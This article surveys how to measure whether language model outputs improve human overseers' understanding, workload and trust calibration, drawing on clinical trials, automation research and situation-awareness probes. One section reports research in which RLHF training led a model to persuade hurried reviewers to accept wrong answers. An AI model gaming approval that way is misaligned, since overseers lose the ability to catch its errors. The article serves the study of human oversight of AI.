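# Measuring whether language model outputs help human overseers: understanding, cognitive burden and trust calibration

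## What does it mean for a model's output to help the person overseeing it?

Language models now draft diagnoses, clinical notes, alarm summaries and computer code. Where a mistake would be serious, an overseer usually has to check the draft before anyone acts on it. The overseer may be a clinician, a control-room operator, or a developer who reviews code written by an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself). Research on how useful outputs are for oversight examines whether they leave the overseer better able to do this job. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a correct output can still leave the overseer no better informed, more tired, or sure of things without good reason.

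Suppose an emergency physician is treating a 58-year-old patient with a fever, a cough and sudden breathlessness. A language model processes the notes and suggests pneumonia, with four paragraphs of reasons. The physician can accept, change or reject the diagnosis. The notes also mention a swollen calf, which would point to a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, but the model's four paragraphs don't mention the calf.

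Those paragraphs could help her in three different ways. First, she may understand the patient better. Researchers call this situation awareness, which consists of knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Here it would mean noticing the calf, seeing that it makes a clot plausible, and expecting the patient to get worse if she only prescribes antibiotics.

She may also reach her decision with a lower workload. Workload is the mental effort and strain that a task puts on a person. Cognitive burden and cognitive load mean much the same thing, and researchers often measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that scores workload from six ratings. Or she may accept good suggestions, reject bad ones, and feel more confident when she has reason to.

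An output can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If the model had produced only the word "pneumonia", she could have accepted it in seconds with almost no effort, but she would have had no better idea of what was wrong with the patient. A full list of findings for and against each diagnosis would have drawn her attention to the patient's calf, but it would have taken several minutes to read near the end of a night shift. A well-argued case for pneumonia might have left her feeling informed and relieved as she sent home a patient with a clot.

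Experiments show similar gaps. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims unaided, with retrieved passages, or with a model's explanations. The time they took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099). They were also overconfident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Healthcare researchers also disagree about which kind of help they are looking for. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that they defined effectiveness inconsistently. Studies of documentation tools measured time savings and staff acceptance, while studies of diagnosis mostly counted correct answers. About 86% of the studies reported a positive result on their chosen outcome, but the reviewers warn against reading that figure as an estimate of how well the collaboration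 works.

### Counting what the overseer catches

Suppose the physician sees 100 patients. Without the model, she diagnoses 70 correctly, which is her unaided performance. The model alone diagnoses 80 correctly, which is its standalone accuracy. Her assisted performance is how well she does when she can see the model's output. If she accepts every suggestion, that is also 80.

So the model has helped her patients, but she has contributed nothing as an overseer. She accepted all 20 of the model's mistakes and would have accepted 40 just as readily.

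A person's reliance on a system is what she does with its advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice *because one can tell the difference*. A physician who decided by tossing a coin would also reject some wrong suggestions, and her acceptance rate alone would not show that she was guessing.

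On a real ward, nobody knows at the time which 20 suggestions are wrong, so researchers often use planted errors, mistakes they insert deliberately to know what an overseer should catch. Rejecting a faulty output counts as a hit, and rejecting a sound one counts as a false alarm. If the physician rejects 15 of the 20 faulty suggestions and 8 of the 80 sound ones, she has 15 hits and 8 false alarms. A nervous colleague might have 18 hits but 40 false alarms. The colleague catches more errors but is worse at telling faulty suggestions from sound ones.

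Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones. A separate quantity, the criterion, written c, measures how readily she rejects outputs.

In a two-step protocol, people answer first, then see the model's output and may revise their answer. This shows researchers what the output changed, which is hard to reconstruct if, for example, a physician reads "pneumonia" in the output before forming her own view.

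### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A doctor who uses a tool is relying on it, though in ordinary speech we would say she "trusts" it. The paper defines trust as the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she has something to lose. It draws on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions if circumstances allow.

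Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. It seems just as possible that a physician with a full waiting room would accept suggestions she half distrusts. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do, and neither measurement can replace the other.

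Lee and See equate a system's trustworthiness with what it can do. Trust is well calibrated when it matches this capability, overtrust when it exceeds it, and distrust when it falls short. Calibration also applies to a person's confidence in their own judgments. In general, it is the match between stated confidence, or trust, and how often the judgment or system is right. If the physician is well calibrated and says she is 90% sure of each of fifty diagnoses, about 45 of them should be correct.

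Trust that matches a system's average capability can still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See use two further terms, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when large differences in capability go with large differences in trust. It has high specificity when it follows particular functions and moments instead of the system as a whole. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time overall, but nearly always right about pneumonia and right only half the time about lung clots. A physician who trusts it "about 80%" is well calibrated on average but trusts it far too much when a patient may have a lung clot.

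The clinical evidence on trust looks thin. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of those used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 used calibration measures, with some studies using more than one method. Twenty-eight found that trust, confidence or willingness to use the system went up. These increases are good only if the systems warranted them, which self-report scales cannot show.

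### What research on automation had already found

These concepts come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, much of it done in cockpits, on ships and in factories. Lee and See open with cases of both kinds of failure. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course, for 24 hours by their account, before it ran aground. In contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost any benefit they could have brought.

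*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had explained why to expect this sort of trouble. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. Taking over requires skills, which fade without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build that picture, but an operator who only watches does not have it when the alarm goes off.

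People also fail at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. The classic fix is to ask operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious irony applies directly to the physician. The plant has a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer considers more variables, and works faster, than the operator can, so the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She advised that if a person must monitor the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that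 the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She also reports a study by Ephrath in which performance was *worse* with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard names for problems in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. This third term is useful because it puts some of the blame for an operator's inattention on whoever designed her job.

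Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together research on complacency, which is a failure to watch the machine closely enough, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own checking. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. The review found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This suggests that an experiment with one task on one screen will show less complacency than an emergency department would, because staff there have to divide their attention among many tasks.

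According to slides hosted by NASA, automating more of a system makes it more helpful when it works but causes greater problems when it fails. The slides link people's poor response to failures with a loss of situation awareness and propose transparency as the remedy.

### What language models change

A language model can explain any of its answers in readable sentences, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes why these explanations are less useful than they seem. Earlier AI systems were narrow, reliable and opaque, so explanations were meant to persuade users to trust systems that deserved it. A language model will answer almost any question with confidence, and neither the answer nor the explanation comes with a guarantee. The explanation may also have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

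Palod and colleagues then gave high-school graduates eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with a model's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants had to say which. Those who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones (the second figure follows from the accuracy the paper reports). Those who also saw an explanation arguing for each answer accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones.

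The paper calls such explanations persuasive but not informative. Its results are somewhat more favorable to them, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Of the answers accepted by people who had no explanation, 47% were wrong, the highest share of any group. With 25 participants per group, small differences could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that readers respond to the form of the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate, from a model's explanation alone, how likely its answer was to be correct. People tended to guess too high, and longer explanations raised their estimates even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now superseded, so the size of the overestimate may well have changed, but readers'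 tendency to trust longer explanations is less likely to have disappeared. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment with 1,364 participants, found that seeing a model's answer together with its stated confidence also substantially raised people's own reported confidence.

Older research mostly dealt with machines whose outputs were simple. An alarm sounds or stays silent, and over some weeks an operator can learn that it is wrong one time in five. Free text gives her no single error rate to learn. A model's four paragraphs can be right about the fever but wrong about the antibiotic dose, and can leave out any mention of the calf, so a single "accept" covers a dozen separate judgments.

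The output also depends on who asks for it and how. A physician who types "does this look like pneumonia?" may get a different answer from a colleague who types "what could explain this?" If she has framed the case badly, the model can repeat her mistake in its answer, which can then look to her like independent confirmation. The same question can also produce different answers on different occasions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Swoopes and colleagues that found that chat interfaces can hide this randomness, and that users then struggle to calibrate their trust.

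Outputs can also be long and unstructured enough to overwhelm the reader, as the same paper notes. A developer whose agent has changed several thousand lines of code will not read them all with equal care and has to choose what to check. Her position is similar to that of Bainbridge's operator, who could only judge whether the computer's decisions looked acceptable.

Strong and colleagues describe this kind of checking as hidden work that figures for time saved may leave out entirely. Clinicians verify outputs, settle disagreements, deal with false positives and write down their reasons. Strong and colleagues also see a risk that checking becomes passive when the model drafts and the clinician signs.

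Whether an output helps an overseer depends partly on how it is presented. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, a design proposal for interfaces that language models generate, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) draw on accessibility standards to argue that what reviewers see must be understandable as well as correct. They report no user study, so whether plainer text improves oversight remains to be tested.

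Each of the three goals needs its own kind of evidence, and each has a cheaper substitute that is easy to mistake for it.

| Goal | Evidence that can show it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer understands the situation better | She answers questions about the case more accurately than people who did not see the output | She says that the output was clear |
| She spends less effort | Her workload falls, counting the time she spends checking, and she misses no more errors than before | She finishes faster |
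| Her acceptance and confidence fit the quality of the advice | She accepts sound outputs, rejects faulty ones, and is surer when she is right, in cases where the researchers know the truth | She reports more trust, or accepts more suggestions |

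## Why do model scores, user ratings and simulated users not settle the question?

Collecting that kind of evidence takes real overseers, cases with known answers, and often months of work. Developers and hospitals tend to have figures that are easier to collect, such as the model's test scores and user ratings, and they can ask another model to grade its outputs or play the part of a user. None of these figures measures whether an overseer did her job better.

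### Good models and unimproved physicians

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, while the rest had only the usual resources. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored all of these parts, so the scores cover the physicians' reasoning as well as their final answers.

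Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

A hospital that had seen only the 92% might have expected its physicians to improve by 15 points or more. Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting could explain the gap, because they had refined their own prompt over several rounds and included the whole case, while the physicians had no training in prompting. They also thought a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that did not fit the diagnosis. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists other possible explanations, such as physicians sticking to their first impression and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted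 it. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* sorted physicians' chat logs from two randomized trials by how much of the case the physician had entered. Some physicians pasted the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote their own summary, and some typed short queries as they would into a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores. Giving the model all the facts therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and some of the loss in performance may happen after the model answers.

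GPT-4's 92% score also comes from cases that clinicians had already written up, with the history, examination and test results in order. On a ward, somebody has to notice a sign such as a swollen calf before anyone can type it into a chatbot, and the score doesn't measure that part of the job.

Other trials have mostly found better results for clinicians working with a model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customized GPT system each assessed the case independently, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the system's assessment came first and 82% when theirs did, compared with 75% with traditional resources. The system alone scored 90%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients.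 GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

The gains can be much larger for beginners. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students solved three cases each. Students with GPT-4o gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. Students with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

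The benefit has been harder to find with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had a language model's help and 2.0% of the others, not a significant difference. With so few failures, even a useful tool could lower the rate only slightly.

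Similar standalone scores can go with very different gains. GPT-4 scored 92% alone, and physicians scored about 2 points higher with it than the 74% they scored without it. The system in *From Tool to Teammate* scored 90% alone, and clinicians scored 7 to 10 points higher with it than the 75% they scored without it. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the comparison isn't clean, but they also clearly differed in how clinicians worked with the model. The format of the advice may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that format had a large effect in a radiology experiment.

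Even a large gain would not show good oversight, because a physician could achieve it by copying GPT-4's answers, mistakes included. Some researchers therefore run trials with planted errors.

### Where the answer gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined the conversations to see what goes wrong. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms in one of ten written scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

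When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models. The models alone correctly identified what to do next 56.3% of the time, while people who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

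The transcripts show losses at two points. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with a person, they named one in only 66% to 73%, often because they did not have all the facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. People then included a relevant condition in their final answer in fewer than 35% of cases, so they left out about half of the correct suggestions they had seen.

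People were poor at picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. People's final answers were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions in them correct. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

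Bean and colleagues then checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

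The participants were members of the public, whereas a physician would know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to doubt. The models also date from 2024. Newer models probably score higher on their own and may be better at asking for missing facts. But as Bean and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether that would help real users or only widen the gap between the models' scores and the users'.

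### Which comparison counts?

A single trial can be a fluke, so it helps to look at many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It tested for *augmentation*, which means that the combination beats people alone, and for *synergy*, a harder test in which the combination must beat whichever of the two does better alone.

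To compare experiments with different scoring systems, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The effect size g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the combination scored 5 points above the baseline.

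People and AI together performed clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination scores about 6 points above unaided people and 2 points below the better performer.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. They were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the combination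 did better than either. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's advice. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Combination minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 points |
| Diagnosis, *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | −8 or −5 points |
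| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% | +9 points |

(The gap in the second row was not statistically significant.)

This counts against the idea that a person can simply watch over a model that outperforms her. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as is usual in oversight.

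However, the −0.23 result does not show that hospitals should remove the physician, because most of the experiments measured average accuracy, which counts a missed lung clot and a missed cold as one mistake each. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if she prevents a few very serious errors, even if she lowers average accuracy. They also consider unaided people a reasonable baseline where law or ethics rules out full automation. For a hospital that could never let the model act alone, it matters more that the physician and model together outperform the physician alone than that they outperform the model.

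The experiments also used a mix of older systems. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Only about 10% came from tasks in which they created something open-ended, where combining people with these systems looked more promising. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about any particular tool.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The results across 420 papers were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in the new one they were associated with larger gains over unaided people.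 This change may not hold up, because the human checks on the agents' work were small and the comparisons between types of experiment are exploratory.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* included how the AI performed alone. For the other 91%, no one can tell whether the person improved on what the model would have done without them.

A standalone score is still useful because it shows roughly how many mistakes an overseer will face, and because in both meta-analyses people gained more from an AI that outperformed them. But it doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge, or how many of its mistakes, will end up in the overseer's decision.

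### Satisfied physicians and missing references

User ratings include the user's judgment, which test scores leave out. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from five hospital physicians in Israel. Each physician submitted five real clinical dilemmas and received four written responses to each, for 100 responses in total. Three came from language models (GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine), and a human researcher wrote the fourth without using a language model. All had a similar length, layout and style, and the physicians did not know the source of each response. They rated the responses from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the information was relevant, clear and reliable.

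Another researcher checked the references and found that about 65% of those in o1's responses did not exist, while OpenEvidence's responses contained no invented references. This difference had no visible effect on the physicians' satisfaction. Across the model-written responses, ratings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality and relevance of the cited literature. The median overall rating was 4 out of 5 for both the models and the human researcher, though the human's responses scored somewhat higher on reliability, clarity and new information.

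The study had only five physicians and did not measure whether the advice was correct. Advice with terrible references can still be good, and a physician who knows the subject may have judged it on its merits. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect that automation bias explains the physicians' satisfaction. It's also possible that nobody looked up the references, since the questionnaire did not ask about them. Whatever the reason, a reader could not tell from the satisfaction ratings that many of the references did not lead to a source, and references are one of the few ways an overseer can check a claim she can't verify from memory.

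Ratings can also reflect what people expect of a machine. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated a model's outputs. Only 41 reported that the evaluators were blind to the source of the text, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

Users are still the best source on some questions. Only the physician can say whether a summary is tedious, whether its layout makes sense to her, or whether she would open it again. A tool that everyone hates will probably go unused, however accurate it is. But the physician can't report mistakes she didn't notice, and those mistakes matter most for oversight.

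### When models train on approval

The gap between approval and correctness matters more when developers use approval to train the model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick which of two answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the people choosing could not spot a certain kind of mistake, the training does nothing to discourage it.

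Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and reviewers approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones:

approved answers = 70 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.40 = 63 + 12 = 75

Training could raise the number of approved answers to 80 out of 100 by making the model more accurate. If 80 answers were right, reviewers would approve 72 of those and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Training could also reach 80 approvals by making the wrong answers more convincing. If accuracy stayed at 70% and reviewers approved 57% of the wrong answers, they would approve 63 right answers and 17 wrong ones. The approval rate would be the same in both cases, but reviewers would approve about twice as many wrong answers in the second.

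*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found something close to the second case. People had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted its wrong answers more often. It had learned what got approval from people in a hurry, though nobody had trained it to deceive them.

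Models and training methods have changed a lot since then. Developers now also train models on problems where software can check the answer, such as code that must pass a set of tests, which weakens the incentive to persuade. But a draft diagnosis has no such test, and the physician reading it may also be in a hurry.

### Letting a model play the user

Researchers can also replace human users with simulated ones. They give a language model a role and a task, let it talk to the system under test, and record what it decides. This costs very little and can run overnight.

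Bean and colleagues simulated users for their medical scenarios by telling a model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. They gave it the symptoms and had it consult one of the three assistants before answering the same two questions as the human participants. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while the human participants did so less than 34.5% of the time.

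The odds ratio that Bean and colleagues report implies that the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have wrongly concluded that the assistants helped, when real people did worse with them than without them.

The simulated patients were also much more uniform than real ones. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. They were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing the level of care, people did only 2 to 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results.

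It isn't hard to guess why. A model playing a patient has the whole scenario in front of it and writes clear, complete messages. It may be told to have no medical knowledge, but it still reads the answer with the patience of a machine. (That is a guess, since the study did not test the reasons.)

### Letting a model grade the output

Researchers also use models as judges, giving a model an output and a list of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and asking it for a score. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) reviewed this practice in healthcare in *Artificial Authority*. In one method, G-EVAL, the judge first writes out steps for applying each criterion, then fills in a form. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4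 × 5 = 4.4. Other researchers use a panel of different models, which can reduce the effect of any one model's quirks.

Model judges can agree well with clinicians. In one study in the review, a model judge's scores for summaries of patient records had an agreement of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, where 1 would be perfect. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about 10 minutes.

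Agreement was much weaker on some of the things an overseer would care about most. In another study, five models judged answers to patients' questions, and their judgments were compared with the median label from three experts. On average, the models matched that label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether anything was missing and 70.0% on how much harm the answer could do. The four paragraphs about pneumonia have this kind of omission, because every sentence in them may be true but they never mention the calf.

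Model judges can also favor text that resembles their own. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-EVAL gave GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores than human-written ones, even when human readers preferred the human-written ones. Training a model on such scores could reinforce the bias.

Better judges would fix some of this, but even one that agreed perfectly with clinicians would only predict how they would rate the text, not whether they would notice what was wrong with it. The physicians in Israel showed that these can be quite different.

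### Forecasting workload, and the case for screening

A more ambitious use of simulation is to predict how hard a task will feel. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to forecast people's answers to the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and compared the forecasts with real answers from 162 people. The tasks were drafting an email, buying things on a website and solving a mystery with a chatbot. Each had a basic version, an inherently more complex version, and a version with needless obstacles, such as cluttered text or product names that appeared only when the cursor passed over them.

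The forecasts were best when the agent played the role of a human and carried out the task before answering. Its average ratings then correlated with people's at up to 0.834. This is high, but it covers all six of the questionnaire's ratings together, so some of it may come from easy predictions, such as that writing an email takes more mental than physical effort.

The agents correctly predicted that both harder versions would feel harder than the basic one. They were less reliable at comparing the harder versions with each other. On the website, people found the needless obstacles more taxing than the extra complexity, but the agents predicted the opposite. They also got the order wrong for the email task, where people's ratings of the two versions differed only slightly, and models from two other companies made the same mistake. The agents' comments on the website never mentioned the hidden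 product names, which take up a person's time and patience, and this may help explain the error there.

Kuo and colleagues want designers to use forecasts to improve early versions, so that human participants spend their time on designs worth testing. They do not propose that forecasts replace human studies. This approach seems right, and it applies to model judges as well. If a judge finds that a summary contradicts the patient's record, there is little point in paying ten physicians to read it. Similarly, a simulated user that gets stuck on a broken form reveals a real fault at almost no cost.

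Passing such a screen means much less, because the simulated patients did well with assistants that did not help real patients. Screening is also a poor way to choose between two designs that both work. Suppose a hospital has 30 possible layouts for its diagnostic summaries but can test only three with physicians. It could sensibly use a judge to reject layouts that produce invented references or contradict the notes. If 12 remain, the agents' workload forecasts would be an unreliable basis for choosing the final three, and a short pilot with a few night-shift physicians would probably be better.

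## How can one test whether a person understands the situation better?

A pilot with a few night-shift physicians has to include questions they can get wrong, because asking them whether the summary was clear isn't an adequate test of understanding.

The subject of the questions also matters. A physician who reads four paragraphs on pneumonia might come to understand the patient better, understand the model's reasons, or learn where the model tends to go wrong, and she can gain one of these without the others. She could follow the argument for pneumonia perfectly and still know nothing about the patient's calf. She could also know from experience that the model often misses lung clots, which is a good reason to look at the patient's legs, without knowing why it misses them.

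| What she may understand | A question she can get wrong | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, the plant or the code | Which findings does pneumonia not explain? | Probes, quizzes, explaining the case to a colleague |
| The output's reasons | Would the model still suggest pneumonia if there were no fever? | Predicting the model's answer to an altered case |
| The model's strengths and limits | Is the model wrong more often about pneumonia or about lung clots? | Predicting where the model will fail, checked against its record |

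### Stopping the task and asking

The best-known tests of the first kind of understanding come from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. She divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A person can pass one level and fail the next. For example, the physician might remember that the calf was swollen but not understand what the swelling meant.

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which she developed for military pilots. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness Measurement*, call it a "freeze probe" technique, because it freezes a simulation of the job. It works like this:

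1. Find out what a person doing the job needs to know, by interviewing experts and breaking the job down into its goals.
2. Turn this into questions, with some at each level.
3. Run the simulation, stop it at a random moment and blank the displays.
4. Ask the questions, then restart the simulation.
5. Compare the answers with what was true at the moment of the freeze.

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, questions that test a person's understanding should be clear, relevant to the job and not about opinions, and their answers should be easy to mark right or wrong. The paper also reports that the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) detects differences better when researchers ask the questions at random times than when they ask them all at the end.

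Suppose the physician has read a model's summary of her patient's record. The record also shows that the patient had knee surgery two weeks ago and that oxygen levels have fallen from 96% to 91% since arrival. The researcher closes the summary and the record, and asks questions such as these:

| Level | Sample probe | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What was the latest oxygen reading? | 91% |
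| Perception | Has the patient had surgery in the past month? | Yes, on the knee |
| Comprehension | Which recorded findings does pneumonia not explain? | The swollen calf |
| Comprehension | What do the surgery and the calf together make more likely? | A blood clot |
| Projection | If the patient has a clot and gets only antibiotics, what is likely to happen? | Breathing and circulation may get worse |

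The correct answers to the perception questions are in the record. For the other questions, a few experts who have read the whole record should agree on the answers before the study begins.

Researchers have to write the test questions from the patient's record, not from the model's summary. If the summary leaves out the patient's swollen calf, questions based on it will too, and a physician who has memorized the summary will get full marks. The test should also include plenty of questions about other things, or the physician will start looking for swollen legs.

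The same approach works for other overseers. Researchers have adapted SAGAT for process control rooms and called the new version SACRI. After reviewing an agent's code, a developer could close the file and say what the program will do if a customer's address is missing.

Scores are simply the share of questions answered correctly, but researchers should keep the levels apart. Suppose 20 physicians see the summary along with the record, 20 see the record alone, and each answers five questions per level. That gives 100 answers per level in each group:

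| Level | Correct with summary | Correct without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 88 | 70 |
| Comprehension | 61 | 66 |
| Projection | 46 | 53 |
| All 300 answers | 195 (65%) | 189 (63%) |

With these invented numbers, the summary helped physicians remember facts, but they got slightly worse at working out what the facts meant. The overall score suggests only that the summary helped a little.

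Endsley ran two studies to test whether freezing the task disturbs it and whether people forget what they knew once the screen goes blank, and found neither to be a problem. Salmon and colleagues still count intrusion as a drawback, along with the need for a simulation, since a real emergency can't be frozen.

Desk work is easier to interrupt. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a military training exercise stopped twice a day and resumed once staff had answered a questionnaire on their monitors. A hospital could do something similar with simulated patients. But a test from memory may be unfair to physicians in a way it isn't to pilots, because a physician can normally reopen the record. She may have forgotten the oxygen reading but know exactly where to find it. Memory matters less for the comprehension questions, and researchers could let her answer some of those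 with the record open.

In 2021 Endsley pooled 152 studies and reported that SAGAT had detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 that had used the method as intended. But *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, notes that all the evidence for SAGAT's validity in those reviews comes from Endsley's own reviews, which raises a concern about independence. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* examined 15 instruments and called them all promising, but could not recommend any as the most suitable because high-quality evidence was lacking.

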